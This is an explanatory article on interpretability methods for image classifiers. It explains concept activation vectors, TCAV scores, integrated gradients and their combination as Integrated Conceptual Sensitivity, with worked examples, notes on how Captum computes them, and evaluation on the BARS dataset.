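# Integrated gradients applied to concept activation vectors

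## What do concept activation vectors and integrated gradients each measure?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that represents a concept a person can name, such as "striped" or "red". Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a network's output on one input among the parts of that input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Both are interpretability methods, used to study why a trained network gives the outputs it does. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combined the two into Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which measures how much a named concept contributed to a single prediction, something neither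 method measures alone.

### Activations and feature maps

Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for a photograph is that layer's activation for the photograph, written $a$.

In a convolutional network, a layer's activation has a spatial layout. Each learned filter slides over the image and produces one number at every position, and the grid of numbers from one filter is called a feature map, or channel. A layer with 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions produces 100,352 numbers per photograph. Kim and colleagues flatten these numbers into one vector, so each photograph becomes a point in a 100,352-dimensional space.

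The network outputs a logit for each class, a raw score that a final function converts into a probability. Splitting the network at the chosen layer gives two functions: $f$, which maps a photograph $x$ to its activation $a = f(x)$, and $h_k$, which maps that activation to the logit of class $k$.

The individual numbers in $a$ mean little to a human reader. Kim and colleagues describe the problem as translating between two vector spaces, the network's own and a human one whose axes are concepts. They assumed that a linear translation would capture much of the relationship, and so that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space.

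### Building a concept activation vector

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. She first collects photographs of striped things as concept images and, usually, random photographs as negative examples. For one of their classes, dumbbells, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library Captum, uses 120 pictures of striped textures and several sets of 120 random photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. "Striped" need not be one of the classes the network learned, and the analyst does not change the network.

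She then runs both sets through the network as far as the chosen layer and records the activations, which gives her two clouds of points. A linear classifier looks for the flat boundary that best separates the clouds. It supplies a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that, as nearly as possible,

$$a \cdot w + b > 0 \ \text{ for concept images}, \qquad a \cdot w + b \le 0 \ \text{ for negative examples}.$$

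The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept images. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the CAV, $v$, which has length 1.

The activations of the concept images and the negative examples usually overlap, so the classifier can't separate them perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent. There is no single agreed way to find the direction. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyses logistic regression, but reports that the original software defaults to a support vector machine. It also describes a cruder method that needs no boundary, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the concept images.

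Kim and colleagues checked the classifier's accuracy layer by layer on held-out images. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while people and objects became easier to separate in the later layers. But accuracy shows only that a layer encodes the concept. A network may carry information about colour in its activations without using it to compute the class. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the CAV methods as an attempt to close this gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses. Closing it requires measuring how the output changes along the concept's direction, as well as finding that direction.

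### From a slope to a score for a class

Conceptual sensitivity (CS) is the slope of the class output when the activation moves a little way along the CAV:

$$\mathrm{CS}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a + \epsilon v) - h_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each number in the activation, and its dot product with $v$ gives the rate at which the logit changes along $v$. For example, if a layer has only two numbers, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, 1), then the conceptual sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A step of 0.1 towards "striped" therefore raises the zebra logit by about 0.2.

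That is a number for one photograph. To speak about zebras in general, Kim and colleagues take all the photographs of the class and report the share for which conceptual sensitivity is positive. They call the procedure Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, and the share is the TCAV score:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } \mathrm{CS}(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}.$$

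A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the class output for almost every example in the class. A score near 0 means that it almost never does, and 0.5 means that there is no consistent effect. In Captum's example, with 50 zebra photographs and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, stripes scored 1 in all three layers when the negative examples came from one random set. With another random set, the score was 0.98 in two of the layers because the slope had the opposite sign for one photograph. (Captum averages each slope over five steps of a path instead of taking it only at the photograph, but it counts the signs in the same way.) Kim and colleagues found expected associations, such as stripes with zebras and red with fire engines, but also some less welcome ones, such as the concept "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron".

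A high score can also arise by chance, because any two sets of images, even two sets of random photographs, will yield a CAV and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the CAV and its score, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs as negative examples, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are built from two sets of random photographs. This comparison is safer when random directions score far from 0.5. Current practice uses less computation. *E-TCAV* (2026), for instance, uses 30 runs per concept and a threshold of 0.05.

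The test does catch errors. In one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test rejected it. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept. But to pass, a concept needs a consistent score across runs, which it can have even if its effect is very slight.

### What the sign leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on whether each slope is positive. If, in each of a hundred zebra photographs, a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 3 and a step towards "grassland" raises it at a rate of 0.003, both concepts score 1.

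Something similar happens with real networks. Schrouff and colleagues tested four concepts on the ImageNet class "basketball": the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey. All four scored 1. When they used ICS, which keeps the size of the effect as well as its sign, the ball ranked clearly first, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and the jersey. Captum prints the average size of the slopes next to the share of positive signs, so its output shows differences in size that the share leaves out. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the share was 1 with either set of random photographs, but the average size was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other.

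Kim and colleagues mention that a score could use the sizes of the slopes instead of only their signs. Schrouff and colleagues give a decent reason not to do this, which is that nobody knows the scale of the slopes in advance. Without a scale, we can't tell whether 2.20 is large for that layer or whether the drop to 1.08 means anything. Signs don't depend on scale, so TCAV scores can be compared, but they leave out the size of the effect, which is what most people would understand by "importance".

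The TCAV score can also be unstable, because each image counts as 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its slope. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) consider a concept with almost no influence, whose slopes are all close to zero. Tiny changes in the CAV can then flip votes from 0 to 1. Adding random example images steadies the CAV, whose variance falls roughly in proportion to one over their number, but the votes near zero can stay as erratic as before. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and would draw opposite conclusions from them. Schnoor and colleagues propose a graded vote, in which a slope near zero counts as about a half. This makes the score more stable, but it still gives only one figure for the whole class.

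### Integrated gradients and saturation

Integrated gradients starts from a different problem: given one input and one output, how much of the output is due to each feature of the input? The obvious answer is to take the gradient at the input, since a feature with a steep slope would seem to matter more than a feature with a shallow one. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with a network small enough to check by hand,

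$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the output climbs from 0 to 1, and from there on it is flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input and took the output from 0 all the way to 1.

This is saturation, and the functions that turn logits into probabilities routinely produce it. A sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, is steep in the middle and almost level at both ends. Let $s$ be the amount of stripe in a picture, between 0 and 1, and let the probability of "zebra" be $\sigma(10s - 5)$. Going from no stripes to full stripes raises the probability from 0.007 to 0.993, so the stripes produce the prediction. Yet the slope at $s = 1$ is only about 0.07, compared with 2.5 at $s = 0.5$, because a probability near 1 can barely rise further.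 Kim and colleagues take slopes of the logit, which removes the last sigmoid from the calculation, but units earlier in the network can still flatten, as in the ReLU example.

The remedy is to measure the slope along the whole way up. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, draw a straight line from it to the actual input $x$, and average the gradient over the line. The attribution to feature $i$ is that average multiplied by the distance the feature has travelled:

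$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1. For the stripes, the attribution is 0.987, the full rise in probability. The method needs a baseline because saying that a feature caused something implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, which is a less neutral choice than it looks.

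In both examples the attribution equals the change in the output, and with many features the sum of the attributions does:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the total change in the function. It puts the attributions in the same units as the network's score, so they can be read as shares of that score, which a gradient alone does not allow. For a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs −3 per cent.

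Nobody solves the integral exactly for a real network. One takes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the striped example, five points give 0.980 instead of 0.987. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and used up to 1,000 for a translation network whose output was less linear. Completeness also provides a way to check the approximation, because the points are too sparse if the attributions do not add up to the change in output.

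Attributions can add up to the correct total and still divide it differently, because any smooth path from baseline to input gives the right sum. Take the function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both at 0 in the baseline and at 1 and 3 in the input being explained. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input at 1. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective", but they defend the straight-line path used by integrated gradients because it treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims of uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, rebuilt the case for the method with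 different sets of axioms, so it has respectable theoretical support, though it is not the only defensible choice.

### Maps without names, names without a case

When the features are pixels, integrated gradients produces a heat map of a single image. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside. The map contains only pixel weights, so people had to recognise the spots as lesions. Averaging the maps of many patients would not show what the network does in general, because the same pixel falls on different tissue in every eye.

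Readers may learn little from such maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and made some of the captions wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied on the image or the caption. They showed 50 crowd workers heat maps, half of them from integrated gradients, and asked which of the two had mattered more to the network. The workers answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Specialists might do better.

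Kim and colleagues also examined a network for diabetic retinopathy, and their results refer to named concepts, which the heat map lacks. For the mildest grade of disease, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up had a fairly high TCAV score, consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. A doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight. But the score describes all the photographs of that grade together, so she can't use it to determine whether aneurysms affected an individual patient's grade.

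Conceptual sensitivity is the slope of a model's prediction in the direction of a concept, measured at a single image. Schrouff and colleagues point out that it saturates as any gradient does. A high value doesn't show how much the prediction changes, because it may accompany a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.92.

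## How is a concept's contribution to one prediction calculated?

Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) handles saturation as integrated gradients does for pixels, by averaging the slope over a straight path from a baseline instead of taking it at one point. The path runs through the activation space of a chosen layer, and the slope is measured along a CAV. Schrouff and colleagues then multiply this average by the activation's distance from the baseline in the CAV's direction.

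The multiplication turns a sensitivity into a contribution. For a photograph of a plain brown horse, conceptual sensitivity to "striped" can be high, because adding stripes might raise the zebra probability steeply. But the horse has no stripes, so stripes can't have contributed to the prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which presents a different concept-based method, makes the same distinction between how strongly an output changes and what contributed to it. It also mentions that the gradients of very deep networks are noisy, which makes sensitivities based on single slopes unstable.

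### The formula

Let $a$ be the activation of the image, $a'$ the activation of the baseline and $v$ the CAV, which has length 1. Schrouff and colleagues work with the predicted probability of the class, so in this section $h_k$ stands for that probability instead of the logit. Then

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \underbrace{(a - a') \cdot v}_{\text{displacement}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha}_{\text{average slope}} .$$

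The displacement is the signed distance from the baseline's activations to the image's, measured along the concept's direction. It is positive if the layer's activations contain more of the concept for the image than for the baseline, negative if they contain less, and zero if they contain the same amount.

The second factor is the average conceptual sensitivity over the path from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the image at $\alpha = 1$. Conceptual sensitivity is a change in probability per unit of distance, so multiplying it by a distance gives a change in probability. If the ICS for "striped" is 0.3, the method attributes 30 percentage points of the zebra probability to movement along the "striped" direction.

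The derivations in the appendix integrate over $\alpha$, so the second factor is a plain average. In the published definition, the integral is written over the line segment between the two activations, which is easy to misread as an integral over distance. Code based on that reading would multiply the score by the length of the path a second time.

ICS is a special case of integrated gradients. If we rotate the axes of the activation space so that one of them lies along the CAV, the activation is still the same point, but one of its coordinates now measures "striped". The integrated-gradients attribution to that coordinate is exactly the concept's ICS. Schrouff and colleagues use this fact in their appendix, and it explains most of the score's properties, including when several scores add up.

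### The procedure

To explain one prediction, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Choose a layer and a class.
2. Fit the CAV in that layer from concept images and negative examples, and divide it by its length.
3. Choose a baseline, such as a black or white image, and run it through the network as far as the layer to obtain $a'$.
4. Run the image through the same part of the network to obtain $a$, and place $m$ evenly spaced points on the line from $a'$ to $a$.
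5. Compute the gradient of the class probability at each point, and average the gradients: $\bar g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla h_k\big(a' + \tfrac{j}{m}(a - a')\big)$.
6. Multiply the displacement by the average slope: $\mathrm{ICS} \approx \big((a - a') \cdot v\big)\big(\bar g \cdot v\big)$.
7. Repeat the last step with CAVs trained on permuted labels, to see what scores arise by chance.

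Other baselines can be used, including some that Schrouff and colleagues build from the CAV itself. In some cases, these alternatives allow a closed formula that doesn't need a path.

The points in the fourth step are activations. The later layers of the network accept any list of numbers of the right length, so the gradient exists at every point. However, the point halfway between the activations for a black image and those for a zebra may be one that no real picture would produce.

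The fifth step takes the most computation. With a fixed baseline such as a black image, this step doesn't depend on the concept, so the analyst can compute $\bar g$ once for each image and class and then score any number of concepts with two dot products each. This makes the permutation test practical, since it requires many extra CAVs. A baseline built from the CAV changes the path for every concept, so the analyst has to recompute the gradients each time.

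Schrouff and colleagues used 50 points for the integral in one place and mention 100 in another. They say most personal computers can handle a single image because they can compute the gradients in parallel, but the points may not all fit in memory for large networks, whose layers may hold hundreds of thousands of numbers. They suggest cleverer ways of choosing the points that need far fewer when the slope changes smoothly. The plain average is still common. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses it to trace a concept's activation back to the pixels. This applies integrated gradients to the part of the network before the concept, while ICS applies the method to the part after.

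### A worked example

Take a layer with only two numbers, $a = (a_1, a_2)$, and let the class probability be

$$h(a) = \sigma(2a_1 + a_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The gradient of $h$ is the slope of the sigmoid multiplied by the weights $w = (2, 1)$. The image has the activation $(1, 1)$ and the baseline has $(0, 0)$. The logit, $2a_1 + a_2$, therefore rises from 0 to 3 along the path, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.953. The rise to be divided is 0.453.

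At the point $\alpha$ the logit is $3\alpha$, so the average slope of the sigmoid over the path is

$$\int_0^1 \sigma'(3\alpha)\, d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(3) - \sigma(0)}{3} = \frac{0.453}{3} = 0.151 .$$

Suppose the first concept's CAV is $(1, 0)$. The image has moved a distance of 1 in that direction, and the average slope along it is 2 × 0.151 = 0.302, so the concept's ICS is 1 × 0.302 = 0.302. For a second concept with the CAV $(0, 1)$, the distance is also 1 and the average slope is 0.151, so its ICS is 0.151. The table also includes a third concept, whose CAV lies diagonally between the other two.

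| CAV | Displacement | Average slope | ICS | Conceptual sensitivity at the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.090 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.414 | 0.320 | 0.453 | 0.096 |

The first two scores add up to 0.453, the whole rise. The corresponding conceptual sensitivities add up to 0.136, less than a third of that rise, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a logit of 3, with a slope of only 0.045.

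With a single sigmoid, as in this example, saturation shrinks both sensitivities by the same factor, so they still rank the concepts correctly. In a deeper network, some units may saturate while others don't, and the slope at the image can then rank the concepts wrongly as well as understate their contributions. For the logit, which is linear in this example, both methods give 2 for the first concept and 1 for the second.

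In the example, five evenly spaced points give the first concept a contribution of 0.260 instead of 0.302. The formula in step 5 samples the far end of each interval, where the sigmoid is flatter, so it underestimates the average gradient. Fifty points give 0.298, and five points in the middle of their intervals give 0.302. The analyst can detect the error with the completeness check before scoring any concept, because the five end points give $(a - a') \cdot \bar g$ a value of 0.390 instead of 0.453.

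### When the scores add up, and when they do not

The attributions to the first two concepts in the table add up exactly to the rise in output because the concepts' directions are perpendicular and there are as many of them as there are numbers in the layer. Schrouff and colleagues show that in any layer, if a CAV belongs to a full set of perpendicular directions, the attributions to all the directions in the set add up to the change in output, as completeness requires.

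Concepts that people choose do not form such a set. The diagonal concept alone scores 0.453, which is the entire rise. If an analyst reports it alongside the other two, the scores total 0.905, twice the rise. Each score is correct by itself, but the diagonal direction is a mixture of the other two. Moving along either of them also moves partly along the diagonal, so the total counts the same evidence twice. "Striped", "zebra" and "horse" probably overlap in this way in an image classifier.

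The total can also fall short because half a dozen CAVs in a layer of 100,352 numbers leave almost all its directions uncovered, and any contribution from those directions isn't assigned to a named concept. ICS scores therefore can't be read as shares of a whole, even though each is in units of probability.

Making the CAVs perpendicular, by removing from each new CAV whatever it shares with the earlier ones, corrects the total but makes each concept's credit depend on the order of the CAVs. If the analyst begins with $(1, 0)$, that concept receives 0.302, and the diagonal is reduced to $(0, 1)$, which receives 0.151. If she begins with the diagonal, it receives 0.453, and $(1, 0)$ is reduced to a direction along which the image has not moved, so it receives nothing. The reduced directions also no longer represent the concepts that the analyst's pictures showed.

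### How a score can exceed 1

A probability can't change by more than 1, and one might expect the same limit to hold for a concept's contribution to it. It doesn't. Keep the same network and baseline but let the image have the activation $(10, -19)$. The logit is 2 × 10 − 19 = 1, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731, a modest 0.231. The average slope of the sigmoid on this path is also 0.231. For the CAV $(1, 0)$ the displacement is 10 and the average slope is 0.462, which gives

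$$\mathrm{ICS} = 10 \times 0.462 = 4.62 .$$

The CAV $(0, 1)$ scores −19 × 0.231 = −4.39. Two large movements with opposite effects have nearly cancelled. The score of 4.62 is correct by the definition, but it does not represent a rise of 462 percentage points in probability, since the concept never raised the probability by that much at any stage of the path.

ICS scores can be far above 1 and still satisfy completeness, as these two scores do by adding up to the rise of 0.231. Scores exceed 1 when large effects cancel. Completeness fails for a different reason, which is that the chosen CAVs overlap or leave directions out. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that ICS does not satisfy completeness, and they explain the missing limit by saying that ICS projects the integrated gradients, which are bounded, onto the concept, and that the projection need not be bounded. However, only the sum of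 the integrated gradients is bounded here. The separate attributions are not, and those of the two numbers in this example are already 4.62 and −4.39 before any projection.

The formula also gives the exact range. Over all possible directions $v$, for one image and one fixed baseline, ICS lies between

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta h - \lVert a - a' \rVert \, \lVert \bar g \rVert\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta h + \lVert a - a' \rVert \, \lVert \bar g \rVert\big),$$

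where $\Delta h$ is the change in output and the double bars denote the length of a vector. For the activation $(1, 1)$ the range is −0.012 to 0.465, so even in that harmless case there is a direction whose score is slightly above the whole rise of 0.453. For $(10, -19)$ it is −5.43 to 5.66. The range is wide when the activation has moved a long way mostly at right angles to the average gradient, because most of that movement leaves the output unchanged.

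Real networks seldom produced such cases in the published experiments. Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw a score above 1, and they told participants in a user study with zebra pictures that scores were usually below 0.1.

### What the sign means

Reversing a CAV turns "towards striped" into "away from striped". Conceptual sensitivity then changes sign, and a TCAV score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. In ICS the CAV appears in both factors, and the two changes of sign cancel:

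$$\big((a - a') \cdot (-v)\big)\big(\bar g \cdot (-v)\big) = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big)\big(\bar g \cdot v\big).$$

Reversing the CAV therefore leaves the score unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the CAV, as with a black image. If the analyst instead makes the baseline by stepping back from the image a fixed distance along the CAV, reversing the CAV puts the baseline on the other side of the image, and the score generally changes. A positive ICS means that the image's movement along the CAV's axis raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered the output.

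Two images with opposite activations, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, show most clearly how ICS differs from conceptual sensitivity. The CAV is again $(1, 0)$. For the second image, the probability falls from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.047. The conceptual sensitivity is 0.090 for both images because the sigmoid has the same slope at 3 and −3. It is positive because more of the concept would raise the output for either image. The ICS is 0.302 for the first image and −0.302 for the second, because the first has more of the concept than the baseline and the second has less.

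The score alone does not show which way the image moved along the concept axis. A positive ICS for "striped" can mean that the image is stripier than the baseline and stripes raise the class probability, or that the image is less stripy and stripes lower it, as might happen for a polar bear. The displacement distinguishes these cases, so it is worth reporting with the score. It also helps explain scores near zero, which arise either because the image hardly differs from the baseline in that concept or because the network hardly responds to it.

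This matters most for concepts defined by contrast. Schrouff and colleagues built some of their CAVs from two opposed sets of pictures, such as men and women, instead of a concept and random photographs. Such a CAV can be named after either concept, and with a fixed baseline both concepts get the same ICS. If an analyst reports "the score for women" without the displacement, readers can't tell whether the photograph lies toward women or toward men from the baseline.

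### From one image to a class

To describe a class, Schrouff and colleagues take the mean of the ICS scores over $n$ of its images:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{\mathrm{ICS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ICS}(x_i).$$

Schrouff and colleagues add that the scores could be summarized in other ways, such as by how the concepts rank in each image. The mean lets the analyst compare one photograph with its class on the same scale. But positive and negative scores cancel, so a concept that adds 0.3 in half the images and subtracts 0.3 in the other half has a mean of zero, the same as a concept that has no effect on the predictions. Schrouff and colleagues plot the whole distribution of scores along with the mean, which would distinguish the two cases.

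### Could the score have arisen by chance?

An ICS, like a TCAV score, can arise by chance. Schrouff and colleagues use a permutation test to measure the scores that meaningless CAVs produce. They draw 100 resamples of the concept images and negative examples and train a CAV on each. For each resample, they also train ten CAVs on the same images with the labels shuffled, so that a striped texture is as likely to be labeled a negative example as a positive one. These shuffled CAVs differ from the real ones only in that they don't represent a concept.

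In the first of the test's two parts, Schrouff and colleagues compare how well the real and shuffled CAVs classify pictures held back from training. A concept passes if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled CAVs do as well as the real ones. This checks that the layer encodes the concept and rejects directions not worth scoring. An analyst who tests six concepts in three layers runs 18 such tests and should expect about one false alarm, so Schrouff and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by 18, which gives about 0.003.

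In the second part, they compare the ICS scores themselves. The 100 real CAVs give a spread of scores for the concept, and the shuffled CAVs give a spread for no concept. If the two spreads overlap, the score is indistinguishable from chance. They can do this for the mean over a class or, unlike in the original TCAV test, for a single photograph. The spread for one photograph shows how much the score depends on the choice of concept images, but not how much it would change for a slightly different photograph.

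Chance scores are usually close to zero. If $v$ points in a completely random direction in a layer of $d$ numbers, the expected ICS is the change in output divided by $d$. This is 0.226 in the two-number example, but about 0.000005 for the same rise in a layer of 100,352 numbers. A score of 0.05 may therefore be a small share of the probability and still be far outside the range expected by chance. However, shuffled CAVs are not completely random, because the classifier fits them to real activations. They may favour directions in which photographs differ a lot, and their scores can spread more widely than this calculation suggests, so it is safer to measure the spread.

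### What current software computes

Captum's TCAV module lets the user choose how to measure the network's response in a layer. The default is the plain gradient. If the user replaces it with layer-wise integrated gradients, as Captum's zebra tutorial does, the module appears to combine the same two methods as ICS, but it produces a different number.

Captum integrates gradients along the right path. It runs the baseline and the image through the network as far as the layer and draws the line between their activations, as Schrouff and colleagues do. By default it uses 50 points along this line, placed and weighted by a rule that suits smooth curves. If the user supplies no baseline, Captum uses an input of all zeros. In the tutorial this represents a uniform grey image, not a black one, because the code first subtracts ImageNet's average colour from each picture.

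The tutorial then switches off the multiplication by displacement, which leaves the average slope along the CAV, $\bar g \cdot v$, the second factor of ICS. This avoids the worst effects of saturation, but it is still a sensitivity, so the brown horse could score as high on "striped" as a zebra. Reversing the CAV also reverses the score's sign. In one layer, Captum prints 1.7528 for "striped" and −1.7528 for the random photographs on the other side of the boundary, whereas ICS would give the same number for both.

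Switching the multiplication on does not produce ICS either. Captum then multiplies each number's average gradient by that number's own displacement, and only afterwards takes the dot product with the CAV. ICS takes both dot products first and multiplies the results. In the two-number network, let the image have the activation $(2, -1)$, which again gives a logit of 3, and let the CAV be $(0.6, 0.8)$:

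| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average slope only: $\bar g \cdot v$ | 0.302 |
| Multiplication number by number: $\sum_i v_i (a_i - a'_i)\, \bar g_i$ | 0.241 |
| ICS: $\big((a - a') \cdot v\big)\big(\bar g \cdot v\big)$ | 0.121 |

The number-by-number version is the literal projection of the integrated gradients onto the CAV. Schrouff and colleagues describe ICS in almost those words, so a programmer could easily confuse the two. They agree when the CAV lies along a single axis, as in the first two rows of the earlier table, but generally differ otherwise.

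Captum's TCAV module also uses the classifier's weights without dividing them by their length. Doubling the weights doubles the result, and their length depends on the classifier's settings and the pictures. This may partly explain why the two sets of random photographs gave such different results (2.20 and 1.08) in one layer of GoogLeNet. The same omission would distort the score more in a custom implementation of ICS, because the calculation uses the CAV twice, so doubling its length would quadruple the score.

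The module's two figures, the share of positive results and the "magnitude", summarize a set of photographs rather than a single one. The module's reference page, Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, defines the magnitude as the sum of the positive results divided by the sum of the absolute values of all results, which would always lie between 0 and 1. The source code instead takes the mean of the results over the images, which can be negative, as in the tutorial's value of −1.7528.

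Published work that uses integrated gradients in TCAV may also not compute ICS. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) replaces plain gradients with integrated gradients, because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an image. The paper describes a path from a baseline image to the input image but keeps the usual TCAV score, so its result still describes a set of images rather than a single prediction.

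An analyst can still compute ICS with Captum's functions. If she wants probabilities, she adds the final softmax, since the tutorial's GoogLeNet returns logits. She runs layer-wise integrated gradients with the multiplication switched off to get $\bar g$ for each photograph, and uses another Captum function to get the activations of the photograph and the baseline. She then divides the classifier's weights by their length, computes the two dot products herself and multiplies them together.

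## Does the score identify the concepts a model uses?

A correctly computed ICS could still give a high score to a concept that has no effect on the network's output. Checking for this requires knowing in advance which concepts the network uses, and nobody knows that for ordinary photographs. Schrouff and colleagues therefore began with artificial pictures whose concepts they could control, then moved on to real photographs and a study with people. Their paper appeared in June 2021 and was revised in January 2022, and its results concern image classifiers of that time.

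### A network that ignores colour

The simplest test uses BARS, a dataset by Goyal, Shalit and Kim. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels and shows one bar on a noisy black background. The bar is either horizontal or vertical and either red or green, and its colour is independent of its orientation. Schrouff and colleagues trained one small three-layer network to recognise the bar's orientation and another its colour. Both classified every test image correctly.

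They confirmed that the orientation network does not use colour. They changed only the colour of the bar in each test image and measured the change in the output, which averaged 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point.

The network's activations nevertheless contain information about colour. In all three layers, the colour CAVs separated red bars from green ones perfectly, just as the orientation CAVs separated vertical bars from horizontal ones. Colour also passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers. The slopes for colour were positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. They were smaller than the slopes for orientation, but the TCAV score does not depend on their size.

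ICS correctly showed that the model used orientation rather than colour. The scores for colour were close to 0. The scores for orientation were around 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones, which is roughly the difference between an undecided output and a confident one.

Some of this success may not come from integrated gradients. The colour slopes were already small, so averaging the slopes instead of counting their signs might also have ranked colour far below orientation. Schrouff and colleagues plot the slopes, but their quantitative comparison compares ICS only with the sign count. The BARS result is therefore stronger evidence against counting signs than for integrating along a path.

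### The Model Contrast Score

To put a number on the comparison, Schrouff and colleagues use the Model Contrast Score (MCS), which Yang and Kim introduced in 2019. It requires two networks: one that must use the concept, because the concept is one of its classes, and one that has no use for it. The MCS is the difference between the concept's scores in the two networks:

$$\mathrm{MCS} = S_1 - \max_k S_{2,k} .$$

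Here $S_1$ is the concept's average score for its own class in the first network, and $S_{2,k}$ is its score for class $k$ in the second. The scores include only images that the network classifies correctly.

For ICS, the MCS should be positive, and Schrouff and colleagues treat larger values as better. For the TCAV score, the ideal MCS is 0.5, because a concept should score 1 where the network uses it and 0.5 where it has no consistent effect. An MCS of 1 is therefore also a mistake, because it means the unused concept scored 0, as if it consistently lowered the output.

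The table gives the median MCS on BARS, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The ICS values use a black image as the baseline.

| Concept | Layer | TCAV (ideal 0.5) | ICS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | first | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Orientation | second | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
| Orientation | third | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) |
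| Colour | first | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Colour | second | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) |
| Colour | third | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

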